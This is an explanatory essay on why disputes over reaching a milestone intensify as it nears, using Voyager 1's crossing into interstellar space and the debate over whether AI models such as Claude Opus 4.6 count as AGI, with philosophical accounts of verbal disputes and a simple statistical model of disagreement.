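# Disputes over whether a contested milestone has been reached

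## What is a dispute about whether a milestone has been reached?

A milestone is an event or a level of achievement that people treat as marking a before and an after, such as the start of a recession, a fusion reaction that gives out more energy than went in, or a machine that matches the human mind. People can agree for decades that a milestone lies ahead and then, once it seems near, disagree about whether they have already passed it. Many of these disputes are partly about what words mean, even though they look like disputes about evidence, and it is hard to separate the two while the argument is still going on. A space probe is a convenient first case because everyone involved worked from the same instrument readings and still argued for years.

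### Voyager 1 at the edge of the solar system

NASA launched Voyager 1 in 1977 to visit the outer planets, and the probe kept going. By 2012 it was nearing the end of the heliosphere, the bubble of plasma (ionised gas) that the Sun blows out around itself and the planets. The plasma outside the bubble came from other stars, which threw it off millions of years ago. Physicists call the boundary the heliopause. They had models of what a probe would find there, but no probe had reached it before.

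On 20 March 2013 the American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society, issued a press release headed "Voyager 1 Has Left the Solar System", according to Universe Today's *Scientists Say Voyager 1 Has Left the Solar System*. The release described a paper by Bill Webber and F. B. McDonald on readings from 25 August 2012. Around that day, cosmic rays trapped in the outer heliosphere fell to less than 1 percent of their earlier level, while cosmic rays from the rest of the galaxy rose to as much as double their earlier level. AGU retitled the release within hours, and it survives as *Voyager 1 has entered a new region of space* (2013). In its text, Webber made a weaker claim than the original headline, saying that the probe was "outside the normal heliosphere" and that scientists were still debating whether it had reached interstellar space.

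NASA denied the claim the same day in *NASA Voyager Status Update on Voyager 1 Location* (2013), a statement from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the mission. The project scientist, Ed Stone, said his team's consensus was that the probe had neither left the solar system nor reached interstellar space. The "last critical indicator", a change in the direction of the magnetic field, had not yet appeared.

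Stone was relying on the magnetic field because the instrument that measured plasma directly had failed in 1980. Solar and interstellar plasma carry different magnetic field lines, so the team used the field's direction to infer the plasma's source, as JPL's *How Do We Know When Voyager Reaches Interstellar Space?* (2013) explains. At the August 2012 boundary, the field became 60 percent stronger but turned by less than 2 degrees.

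The missing density measurement came by luck. Material that burst from the Sun in March 2012 reached the plasma around Voyager 1 thirteen months later and made the electrons there oscillate. The frequency of the oscillations depends on the plasma's density and equals 8,980 × √n hertz, where n is the number of electrons per cubic centimetre. Gurnett, Kurth and colleagues (2013) reported a frequency of about 2.6 kilohertz in *In Situ Observations of Interstellar Plasma with Voyager 1*, which corresponds to a density of about 0.08. The density in the outer layer of the heliosphere is 0.001 to 0.003, while astronomers' remote measurements of interstellar plasma range from 0.05 to 0.22. The group then found a fainter signal from October and November 2012, corresponding to a density of about 0.06. They dated the crossing into interstellar plasma to August by extending the trend backwards, and used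 the cosmic-ray readings to identify the day.

Stone called three meetings of the Voyager team, whose members had to decide how to define the boundary as well as how to interpret the data. On 12 September 2013, the team announced in JPL's *NASA Spacecraft Embarks on Historic Journey Into Interstellar Space* (2013) that Voyager 1 was in interstellar space. The team generally accepted 25 August 2012 as the date of arrival, which would mean the probe had been there for almost seven months when NASA denied it.

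Whether Voyager 1 had left the solar system depended on where the solar system ends. Los Angeles Times' *NASA confirms Voyager 1 has left the solar system* (2013) reported that it had, but NASA had not confirmed this. Astronomers usually extend the solar system to the Oort Cloud, a vast and sparse reservoir of comets, beyond which the gravity of other stars begins to dominate. JPL's *Voyager Goes Interstellar (Artist Concept)* (2013) puts the cloud's outer edge at around 100,000 astronomical units (AU), one AU being the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Voyager 1 was then at 125 AU, and would need about 300 years to reach the cloud and perhaps 30,000 to get past it. Scientific American's *Voyager's Exit To The Stars...In 17,000 Years* put the edge nearer, at about one light year, and calculated that the probe would take some 17,500 years to leave. In ordinary speech, the solar system often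 ends at the last planet, Neptune, which is 30 AU from the Sun. At the 3.5 AU a year that NASA gives as its speed, Voyager 1 must have passed that distance in the 1980s.

| Where the edge lies | What marks it | When Voyager 1 crosses |
|---|---|---|
| The last planet | Distance of Neptune, 30 AU | 1980s |
| Heliopause, by plasma | Jump in density | August 2012 |
| Heliopause, by magnetic field | Turn in the field's direction | Not by early 2023 |
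| End of the Oort Cloud | Other stars' gravity dominates | In roughly 17,500 to 30,000 years |

### What the parties disagreed about

Each row of the table is an interpretation, which is one person's or group's account of what would count as the milestone. Each interpretation has a threshold, the level at which it is satisfied. Contention is the degree to which people disagree about whether the milestone has been reached, and it was high in 2013. Two people who disagree over the sentence "Voyager 1 has left" may be disagreeing about what happened, what the words mean, or what the words ought to mean. Each kind of disagreement would take something different to resolve.

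Part of the Voyager dispute was clearly about what happened. The two sides disagreed about where the plasma around the probe came from, and no choice of definitions could make both right. Nobody knew how dense that plasma was until April 2013, when Gurnett's group measured it. George Gloeckler and Lennard Fisk of the University of Michigan, two members of the wider Voyager team, accepted the measurement but not the conclusion that the probe had reached interstellar space. In their model, solar plasma could become that dense inside the heliosphere. In Science News' *At last, Voyager 1 slips into interstellar space*, Gary Zank, a space physicist outside the study, maintained that nothing within the heliosphere could produce such a density.

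Gloeckler and Fisk then proposed an operational criterion, a test stated in advance whose result settles whether the milestone counts as reached. If the probe was still inside, they argued, it would soon cross a surface where the polarity of the Sun's magnetic field flips, most likely in 2015. According to AGU's *Voyager spacecraft might not have reached interstellar space* (2014), the absence of a flip within a year or two would confirm that Voyager 1 was out. The test had a weakness, because a flip might also mean that the heliosphere had expanded and swept back over the probe, as Alan Cummings, another scientist on the mission, remarked. Lavraud, Opher and colleagues (2023), in *What is the heliopause?*, described a field that had stayed very stable for many AU beyond the boundary, which is hard to reconcile with the predicted reversal. They also reported that the vast majority of their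 field considered the evidence for the crossing overwhelming, but they cite a 2022 paper in which Fisk and Gloeckler, who had proposed the test, still dissent.

The dispute over whether Voyager 1 had left the solar system was of a different kind. A reporter who wrote that it had left and an astronomer who replied that it had thousands of years to go could agree on every instrument reading, because they were using "the solar system" to mean two different regions. Philosophers call this a verbal dispute. The Voyager team resolved it by saying that the probe had entered interstellar space and no longer saying that it had left the solar system. As IEEE Spectrum's *Voyager 1 Hasn't Really Left The Solar System, But That's OK* pointed out, a probe can enter interstellar space without leaving the solar system.

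The dispute over "heliopause" was harder to resolve because the specialists could not separate two meanings of the word and had to agree on what it should refer to. Lavraud and colleagues compare the heliopause with two boundaries near the Earth. Physicists define the plasmapause by a steep drop in plasma density, and the magnetopause by the magnetic field, even though a great deal of solar plasma leaks through it. "Heliopause" had no such agreed definition, so physicists could look to the plasma, the energetic particles or the field. In August 2013 the physicist Marc Swisdak told NPR (2013) that the probe had crossed the heliopause in July 2012, while Stone still required a change in the magnetic field. A few weeks later Stone accepted the plasma evidence, reasoning that the field had only ever been a proxy for plasma.

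That is a good reason, and part of it is factual. Simulations in *On the Rotation of the Magnetic Field Across the Heliopause* (2013) indicated that the field should not turn sharply where the Voyagers cross, so its direction could not serve as a marker. But preferring plasma to the field was also a choice of definition, as Gurnett's group conceded. Their paper ends by suggesting that if solar and interstellar field lines join across the boundary, the definition of the heliopause itself comes into question.

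### Two kinds of vagueness

Words leave room for such disputes in two ways. The first is vagueness of degree, where it is unclear how much of an agreed quality a word requires. For example, everyone agrees that darkness is a matter of how little light there is, and the only doubt is how little counts as dark. People who disagree about whether it is dark yet will usually differ by minutes, and they can settle the matter by picking a number, as laws do to specify when drivers must switch on their headlights.

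Relatives may disagree about whether somebody has grown up because one looks to the eighteenth birthday, another to a steady income, and a third to whether the person's parents still do their laundry. This is vagueness of criteria: it is unclear which qualities count, or how much weight each should get. Setting a numerical threshold will not help until people have agreed on what to measure. A person may satisfy one relative at eighteen and another at thirty-five. The family notices the vagueness and starts to argue only when the person has some of these qualities but not others.

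The dispute over whether the heliopause had been crossed is a case of vague criteria. According to most models, the plasma, particles and magnetic field should all have changed at the same place, but the magnetic field did not change direction on the day of the apparent crossing.

### Artificial general intelligence

The main current dispute of this type is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with the breadth of human ability, though its exact meaning is disputed. The term came into use around the turn of the century. In Scientific American's 2024 article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that researchers were frustrated with a field that was narrowing to single tasks such as chess, where Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov, and wanted to return to the older goal of broadly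 capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who also worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that split the field into people who were after the real thing and everyone else. In both accounts, "general" was meant as a contrast to narrow AI, the systems that each did one job, such as reading zip codes or filtering spam.

People define artificial general intelligence by different qualities. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as the ability to efficiently acquire new skills outside the training data. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind requires all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. An older definition, by Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, even includes the system's own worries and feelings. Definitions also used to include physical skill, but Mitchell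 notes that people dropped it from common definitions once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

These qualities may not all arrive in one machine at the same time. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who doubts that general intelligence exists, observes that cognitive abilities can work against each other, as in young children, who learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. Current AI systems are jagged, meaning that they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2026 that this jaggedness makes long gaps likely between the dates when different definitions are met.

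The degree of ability required is also vague. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a graded scale of AGI on which ChatGPT already counted as "emerging", but, as Scientific American noted, they did not specify which tasks to test or how many a system must perform to count as general. Toner pointed to serious people who had claimed, in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, that AGI had arrived, while others placed it a decade or more away.

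### Loudest near the event

Evidence can quiet a dispute, as it did for continental drift, which geologists fought over for decades until data from the sea floor persuaded most of them by the late 1960s. The dispute over Voyager 1 instead intensified as the probe approached interstellar space. In July 2014, Physics World's *Yeah but no but yeah but no but…* listed reports that the probe had, had not or had very nearly crossed over. The reports dated from 2003, 2009, 2011, and March, June and September 2013, followed by the Michigan challenge in summer 2014. The list is a joke, not a survey of scientific opinion, but the reports did become more frequent.

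When Voyager 1 was on the launch pad in 1977, it had not left the solar system under any interpretation of the phrase. By 2013 it was sending back better information about the boundary than anyone had ever had, yet specialists who had worked on the mission for decades disagreed about which side it was on. Similarly, there was little dispute about whether AGI had been reached while every machine was plainly narrow. Why do people disagree more about whether an event has happened as it gets closer and the evidence improves?

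## How can people use the same word and mean different things?

Reporters and astronomers already meant different things by "solar system" before they argued about Voyager 1 in 2013, but the difference didn't show until the probe neared the edge. People seem to differ like this over many words without knowing it, even words they learned as children.

### Differences that nobody notices

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half of them about animals and half about politicians. Each person got one target from a list of ten, such as "finch", and compared it with all 36 possible pairs of the other nine. For each pair, they said which of the two was more like the target, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Every question came up twice so the researchers could tell a settled opinion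 from a guess. Participants also estimated how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

When asked a second time, people gave the same answer in 88 percent of cases. But two people picked at random agreed only 50 percent of the time, no better than chance.

The researchers then grouped people who had given similar answers about the same word. Their statistical model kept the number of groups small unless the answers justified more, after accounting for inconsistency in each person's own answers. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician.

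A sample of that size will miss rare variants, so the researchers borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have failed to catch. In its basic form, the estimated total is

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

where S is the number of groups found among n people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. A large number of one-member groups suggests that more remain unseen. If 100 people fell into ten groups, four of them with a single member and two with a pair, the formula would give about 14. Using a refined version, Marti and colleagues concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people said whether adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians, produced similar numbers. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split over whether seals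 are graceful.

The participants were largely unaware of this. They expected about two-thirds of other people to agree with them, almost regardless of how many really did. Even when practically nobody shared their answer, most believed they were in the majority. Their estimates rose only on questions where more than about 80 percent of people agreed.

An important limit of the study is that it measured which animals people find alike and which adjectives they apply to them, not which animals they would call penguins. Someone who thinks a penguin resembles a whale and someone who thinks it resembles a chicken will still point to the same birds at the zoo. There is older evidence that people also draw the boundaries of words in different places. In the 1970s William Labov, whose work Marti and colleagues cite, found that people separate cups from bowls at different heights and widths, and that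 they disagree more about odd vessels than about typical ones. The 2023 study did not test abstract or technical terms, so it gives no count of variants for "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). It did find more variants for politicians than for animals, though, and AGI is probably closer to the politicians in this respect.

People's overconfidence that others share their meaning is at least as important for understanding arguments as the variety of meanings. Someone who assumes that most people use a word the way they do has little reason to ask what an opponent means, and will tend to mistake a difference in usage for a factual error.

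### Ban the word and see what is left

In a stock philosophical example, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. William James said in 1907 that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing behind it and on either side of it, which he never does.

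In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers used the squirrel example to work out what makes a dispute verbal. On his account, a dispute is verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means, and partly verbal if it arises only partly from that disagreement. The same sentence can therefore start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual one between another, depending on what they already agree about. Agreement can also be verbal, as when two forecasters both expect AGI by 2035 but mean different things by "AGI".

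One might think that the cure is to ask each side for a definition. But people often use words perfectly well without being able to define them. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, insists that the whale is a fish, even though he knows that it has lungs and warm blood. He and a zoologist could agree on the whole anatomy of the whale, and neither would need a definition of "fish" in order to go on contradicting the other. Chalmers therefore proposed a test that does not rely on definitions:

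1. Ban the disputed word, along with anything both parties accept as a synonym.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and whose truth or falsehood is part of what they were arguing over.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about that sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was verbal.

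The second step needs care because people who disagree about one thing usually disagree about others. As a rough guide, a remaining disagreement is part of the original one if settling it would settle the original. Two people who dispute whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. Settling that question would probably settle the original dispute for both of them. But people who dispute whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to disagree about once they stop using the word "planet".

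The test can fail for very basic words. If a language had only one moral term, "good", people who gave it up could no longer express their moral disagreements, but those disagreements would still be real. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English. "AGI" is probably not such a word, because people have many other words for what a machine can do.

### An argument about Claude Opus 4.6

Suppose two friends, Hanna and Viktor, are arguing in February 2026 about Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model Anthropic released that month. Hanna says it is AGI, and Viktor disagrees. The friends are invented, but most of their opinions come from *AGI is Here*, a post on the web forum LessWrong from the same month, and the comments beneath it.

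They agree to stop using "AGI", "general intelligence" and "human-level". Hanna now says that the model can reason about new problems, make plans, pursue goals and seriously attempt most things a person can do. Viktor replies that an ordinary person can still do some things on a computer that the model cannot, and that the model does not keep learning from its work as a new employee would. Hanna accepts both points, and Viktor accepts that the model can reason and plan and will attempt most tasks.

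Chalmers's shortcut for this stage is to replace the banned word with two numbered ones. AGI₁ is whatever satisfies Hanna's description, and AGI₂ is whatever learns on the job and can do every computer task an ordinary person can. Both friends accept that Opus 4.6 is AGI₁ and is not AGI₂. If they have no remaining disagreement about the model, their dispute was verbal.

Hanna and Viktor may still disagree about why the model fails at some tasks. Hanna thinks the cause is the software around the model, which gives it tools and stores its notes, and that better software would soon fix the problem. Viktor thinks the model itself is weak outside coding and mathematics. They could test this by giving the same model better software and a month of unfamiliar office work.

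| Claim, without the word "AGI" | Hanna | Viktor | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can plan and pursue goals | Yes | Yes | Already agreed |
| It keeps learning on the job | No | No | Already agreed |
| With better software, it could do most office work | Yes | No | A trial |
| Governments should treat it as an emergency | Yes | No | An argument about risks and values |

Whether the trial bears on their original dispute depends on how they would respond to the result. If Viktor would call the model AGI after a success and Hanna would take back her claim after a failure, they were arguing at least partly about the model. If Hanna would call it AGI either way, they have found a good question, but it is different from their original one.

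The last row is harder to classify. Suppose Viktor came to agree that governments should treat the model as an emergency. He might then accept that it was AGI, but only if he thought people ought to use "AGI" for any system that warrants an emergency. The two questions would then be linked only by a view about how to use a word, and Chalmers does not count such links. He would tell the friends to set the word "AGI" aside and argue about what governments should do.

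### When the word is worth fighting over

Hanna might have a good reason to refuse this advice. Politicians and journalists have heard for years that AGI would be momentous, so they will pay more attention to "AGI is here" than to a list of what the model can do. Chalmers himself allows for cases like this. He writes that whether an act counts as "torture" may be a question about a word, but the answer can greatly change how people treat the act.

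Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, developed a theory of metalinguistic negotiation, in which people use a word to argue about how it should be used. In one of their examples, two cooks taste the same chilli. Oscar says that it is spicy and Callie says that it is not spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, and each may be right by their own standard of spiciness. But cooks don't add more chilli powder to food that everyone calls spicy. By using the word as they do, each cook is pressing for a standard that will affect how they season the dish.

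This requires that people can disagree through what they convey, even when what they literally say is compatible. In a simpler case from Plunkett and Sundell, one person says that a helium nucleus has one proton and another says that it has two. On a common theory of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both sentences are true. The two people still disagree, because the first has conveyed that there is exactly one.

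Some arguments about words have a factual answer. A visitor who asks what counts as tall in a country is asking how people there use "tall", and the locals can get this wrong. But the cooks have no established kitchen standard to look up, so they have to set one. The philosopher Peter Ludlow overheard a sports-radio debate in which the callers seem to have been in the same position. They were debating whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century, and they could all know every race the horse had won and still disagree about whether a horse can be an athlete. Plunkett and Sundell think the callers were arguing about how to use the word "athlete". On this account, a disagreement over whether horses deserve a certain kind of praise may explain why the callers argued, but it isn't what they were arguing about.

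Their most serious example is waterboarding. The United Nations defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The US Justice Department once required pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or lasting damage to an important bodily function. Two people who follow different definitions can agree about exactly what happened to a prisoner and disagree about whether it was torture. Replacing the word with "torture₁" and "torture₂" would make their positions clearer, but it would not settle which definition a government should adopt. It would also work poorly in public, because the new terms would lack the strong feelings that most people already attach to "torture".

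The debate over the post *AGI is Here* was about the effects of using the word "AGI". The post argued that the new models were just general enough that people should start applying the label to them. When a reader asked why it was important to say so, the writer answered that it might wake some people up and lead them to act in ways that reduced existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The reader replied that the word was a poor tool for this, because people who heard that AGI had arrived might look at the models, feel underwhelmed and ignore the next warning. The reader thought it would be better to show them what AI could do three years ago, last year and last month. Another reader thought such posts mostly frightened people who were already worried.

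The author also believed that his claim was true, and the first reader doubted that Opus 4.6 would do well outside code and mathematics, so the thread was partly a dispute about facts and not only about a label. Plunkett and Sundell argue that many disputes could be metalinguistic negotiations, but leave it to further investigation to show which ones are. They also hold that people can negotiate over a word without realising it, which makes the idea easy to overuse, since one could redescribe almost any stubborn quarrel about a word in this way. A sensible check is to ask what would change if the other side got its way with the word. If the chilli would taste different or a prisoner would be treated differently, the word is worth arguing about. The dispute over Pluto is harder to judge. Plunkett and Sundell list it among disputes that could be genuine, while Chalmers uses it to show how little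 disagreement can remain once the word is removed.

### Concepts that may never settle

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described some concepts in politics, art and morality as "essentially contested", meaning that their users never agree on a standard for applying them. Evidence doesn't settle the disagreement, even among competent speakers, because the concepts combine a description with a value judgement.

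Gallie set conditions for membership in this class, and Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that "intelligence" meets four of them. The first is that the concept is evaluative as well as descriptive. People who call something intelligent usually credit it with a valuable quality, and they likewise treat AGI as an achievement even when they dread it. The second condition is internal complexity. Intelligence includes memory, planning, learning and much else, so its criteria can be vague, and a survey two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions.

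The third condition is that the concept is open to revision when new cases turn up. AGI has been revised in this way, as common definitions dropped physical skill after machines kept failing at it. The fourth is that rival users know the concept is contested and use this to their own advantage. That fits the people who argue about AGI in public, but it fits the participants in the 2023 study badly, because most of them had no idea that anyone differed from them. Evidently, people can differ a great deal over a concept without it being contested in Gallie's sense, which requires them to notice that they differ.

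Gallie also required an exemplar, an original example that all sides accept as a case of the concept. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether intelligence has one. The human mind is an obvious candidate, since most definitions of AGI compare the machine with people. The definitions differ in what they compare, such as the work a person can do or how quickly a person learns. But people can accept the same exemplar and value different things in it, so this condition may be met too.

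Aguilera Briones concludes from this partial fit only that we should not assume more evidence about what AI systems can do will end the argument. He points out that when researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early model, people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted. This is one episode, in a preprint by a single author, but the argument about Opus 4.6 three years later was partly similar.

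Even if evidence alone cannot end such a dispute, agreeing on who defines the word might. Ishmael called whales fish although he knew they had lungs and warm blood, so better anatomy would not have changed his mind. Few people would now side with him, because most came to let zoologists decide what "fish" means. Nobody has that authority over "AGI". It would be valuable because, as Aguilera Briones observes, whoever sets the definition also determines when a company can announce that it has reached AGI.

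### One meaning, several definitions

Hilary Putnam in 1975 and Tyler Burge in 1979 gave reasons to think that people who define or apply a word differently can still mean the same thing by it. The argument so far has mostly assumed that they cannot. Speakers rely on one another for the meanings of their words, which Putnam called a division of linguistic labour. A driver who tells a mechanic that the carburettor has broken may wrongly believe that a carburettor is part of the exhaust. He is still talking about the carburettor, because he means by the word what people who know about engines mean by it.

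If this is right, people can have different ideas about finches and still mean the same thing by "finch". Some of the variants that Marti and colleagues counted may be different beliefs about the same kind of bird. Hanna and Viktor might share a meaning too. If they both intend "AGI" in the sense AI researchers give it, and the researchers have only one, then Hanna and Viktor contradict each other and one of them is wrong. A commenter on *AGI is Here* took roughly this view. When another reader argued that "AGI" has no strict definition for most people, because they absorb much of its meaning from context, the commenter answered that the term exists as a contrast to narrow AI and that some definitions in circulation are just wrong.

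Chalmers answers the objection by changing the squirrel story. Suppose both quarrellers want to use "go round" as their community does, and the community has only one meaning for it. They now share a meaning, but one of them has misunderstood it. They still agree about every movement of the man and the squirrel, so their dispute is as pointless as before. This is why Chalmers defines a verbal dispute as one that comes from a disagreement about meaning, whether or not the parties' words actually differ in meaning. His test works the same way in both versions, but the quarrel has to be settled differently. In the original, James could tell both sides that they were right in different senses. In the new version, the two can look up how their community uses the phrase, and one of them will turn out to be wrong.

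Plunkett and Sundell reply with the example of two caterers, one British and one American, who are writing a menu together. The British caterer says that the burgers come with chips, and the American says that they don't. Both know that the burgers come with what Americans call french fries and that their dialects differ, so a shared meaning cannot explain why they are arguing. They are arguing about what to print, which will affect what customers expect. The example shows that people can sensibly disagree even when they mean different things by a word, but not that disputes about athletes or AGI are of this kind. Plunkett and Sundell accept that an opponent could explain those disputes in another way.

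In *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, Erich Rast agrees with Plunkett and Sundell that some disputes about values are metalinguistic, but thinks they get the justification backwards when they say that people negotiate over a word because of its existing social role. Borrowing from Putnam, he separates a core meaning, which speakers share because they need to coordinate their behaviour, from a further meaning that they can dispute. This distinction fits the talk about AGI fairly well. Hanna and Viktor both have in mind a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability, so they can discuss AGI without sharing a definition precise enough to settle whether Opus 4.6 qualifies.

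People can appeal to a word's shared meaning only if something has fixed that meaning. Experts have not fixed it for "AGI", because the researchers to whom everyone else might defer use different definitions, as the physicists did with "heliopause". The nature of the thing itself might determine the meaning instead. People referred to water long before chemists discovered what it was made of. If general intelligence is likewise a single thing in nature, "AGI" could refer to machines that have it, and research might one day show that Hanna and Viktor were both using bad definitions. If it is a loose collection of abilities, as Alison Gopnik's doubts about general intelligence suggest, research cannot settle what the word means, and people will have to choose.

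## Why does disagreement grow as the event comes closer?

The simplest explanation for the growing disagreement is that people always meant somewhat different things by a word such as "AGI", but the differences did not matter until the event was close. A rough idea of AGI like the one Hanna and Viktor share was enough for decades, because every machine fell so far short of it that a more precise definition would not have changed anyone's verdict.

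### A trip to New York and a fuzzy cloud

*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, a January 2025 post on LessWrong, compares AGI to a holiday in New York. People who live far away can agree to buy plane tickets, and even someone who would rather drive would head in the same general direction. As the trip gets closer, they discover that some meant the state and others the city, or that one wants Brooklyn and another Broadway, and then they have to choose a theatre, a show and seats. Once they are in Times Square, "Let's go to New York" is no longer a useful direction.

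Brooklyn and Times Square are about five miles apart. From Los Angeles, some 2,500 miles away, the directions to the two differ by at most about a tenth of a degree. From ten miles away, the directions can differ by more than 25 degrees, because the same five miles is a larger fraction of the remaining journey.

Crossing the state line is a closer comparison than choosing a theatre, because it can start a dispute about whether one has arrived. A car coming from the west along Lake Erie enters New York State about 400 miles before Manhattan. A passenger who took "New York" to mean the state can say they have arrived, while one who took it to mean the city can tell the driver to keep going. A better map won't help them, because they already agree about where the car is.

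In the comments, the post's author added that how much people disagree once the event happens depends on how strongly the interpretations correlate. If whatever satisfies one interpretation tends to satisfy the others, people will have little to argue about. The author also inferred from the disagreement over AGI that AGI was near, but that inference needs a separate argument.

Toner makes much the same point with a different image, calling AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of many related points in the space of concepts. Twenty years ago all existing AI lay far outside the cloud, so a vague reference to it was enough. The best systems are now inside it, and they meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others'. She imagines three people who think they are discussing the same thing. One means o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with access to tools. Another means an AI that could run civilisation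 without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like the human brain, including consciousness. Ten years earlier, all three would have agreed that AGI did not exist.

Toner says she means distance between concepts, not distance in time. She thinks "superintelligence", roughly AI that is far smarter than humans in most or all ways, is still useful for indicating a direction, because today's systems are conceptually a long way from it. She adds that nobody knows how many years away it is. The holiday comparison hides this distinction because travellers with a booked flight get closer to their destination in both distance and time, whereas AI could enter the cloud and then take decades to cross it.

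A term may also be misdefined while the event it names is still distant. One of Toner's readers replied that misleading definitions of superintelligence were already starting to circulate. If so, something other than the event's closeness must be causing them.

### The same idea with numbers

A small model shows how much distance alone could explain. It is only an illustration, and its numbers come from no survey or experiment. Suppose that a single number measures the level of AI, and that each person has a fixed threshold on that scale above which they would say that AGI exists. At any given level, a share *p* of people say yes and the rest say no. If we pick two people at random, the chance that the first says yes and the second says no is *p*(1 − *p*). The reverse is equally likely, so the chance that they disagree is

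2*p*(1 − *p*)

This is zero when everyone gives the same answer and peaks at 50 percent when people split evenly. Suppose also that the thresholds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so that about two-thirds of people have thresholds between 90 and 110.

| Level of AI | Share who say yes | Chance that two people disagree |
|---|---|---|
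| 70 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 80 | 2% | 4% |
| 90 | 16% | 27% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 110 | 84% | 27% |
| 120 | 98% | 4% |

Everyone in this model keeps the same definition throughout and is right about what AI can do. Their thresholds differ as much at level 70 as at level 100. Yet the step from 70 to 80 adds only about four percentage points of disagreement, while the step from 80 to 90 adds more than twenty. This would feel sudden to the people involved. As Marti and colleagues found with animals and politicians, people tend to assume that most others share their view, so two friends who had agreed for years might each conclude that the other had become unreasonable.

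The duration of the argument depends on how spread out the thresholds are and how fast AI improves. The share of people who say yes goes from 5 to 95 percent over a distance of about 3.3 standard deviations, which takes

3.3 × standard deviation ÷ speed of progress

At 10 points a year, that is 3.3 years. With a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10, it would be about 10 years, and the disagreement would start much earlier. At level 70, 27 percent of pairs would already disagree, compared with 0.3 percent in the table.

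Voyager 1 is an extreme case because it would take up to 30,000 years to travel between the nearest and farthest edges of the solar system that people had in mind. The Voyager team avoided the wait by dropping the phrase, and Toner expects something similar for AGI. In the model, people agree again once AI has passed nearly everyone's threshold, but she thinks that in ten years people will probably find talk of reaching AGI outdated.

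The model also separates forecasts of when AGI will arrive from forecasts of when people will agree that it has. Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* reported that in autumn 2023 experts split almost evenly over whether there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. If consensus means that 95 percent say yes, then with a standard deviation of 30 it comes about five years after half of people are convinced. An expert could therefore expect AGI by their own definition in the mid-2030s and still answer no to the question about consensus by 2040.

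### Why better evidence doesn't prevent it

So far everyone in the model knows the exact level of AI. Real people have to estimate it, and their estimates differ too. If their errors have nothing to do with their thresholds, the two sources of variation combine as

√(*a*² + *b*²)

where *a* is the standard deviation of the thresholds and *b* that of the errors. Suppose both are 10. The combined figure is about 14, and at level 70 roughly 3 percent of pairs disagree. Now suppose that AI advances to 90, and that the evidence meanwhile becomes so good that the errors disappear. The combined figure falls to 10, but 27 percent of pairs now disagree.

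This is one way disagreement and evidence can grow together, as they did around Voyager 1. Better measurements reduce errors but don't change people's thresholds. Thresholds matter more near the event, because even a small difference between them is enough to put people on opposite sides. If most of the variation had come from errors, better evidence could have reduced the disagreement even as the event approached.

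### Jaggedness pulls the definitions apart

The least realistic part of the model is its single scale. Toner points out that the differences between definitions might not have mattered much if AI had progressed smoothly, say from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, or from preschooler to PhD graduate. A machine would then have met all the definitions at about the same time. This was natural to expect, because abilities tend to come together in people. A person who can write a competent legal brief can usually also remember what a colleague told them yesterday, but an AI system can have the first ability without the second.

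Suppose that in the model, a third of people judge AI by its coding, a third by its office work and a third by how well it learns on the job. In each group, the level people require averages around 100, again with a standard deviation of 10. If the three abilities advance together, the argument lasts 3.3 years, as before.

Now suppose that coding runs 35 points ahead of office work and learning runs 35 points behind it. When office work is at 65, coding is at 100, and half of the people who care about coding already say yes. When office work reaches 135, learning is only at 100, and half of the people who care about learning still say no. Measured by the level of office work, the thresholds now have a standard deviation of about 30, and the share of people saying yes takes about nine years to rise from 5 to 95 percent, even though each person's standard for how much of an ability is enough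 has not changed.

When office work is in the low 80s, most people who care about coding say yes and almost everyone else says no. A year of progress around that point raises the share who say yes only from about 30 to 36 percent, so AI can improve a good deal while hardly anyone changes sides. Interpretations form three clusters here, whereas the author assumed in the comments on the New York post that they cluster around a single average.

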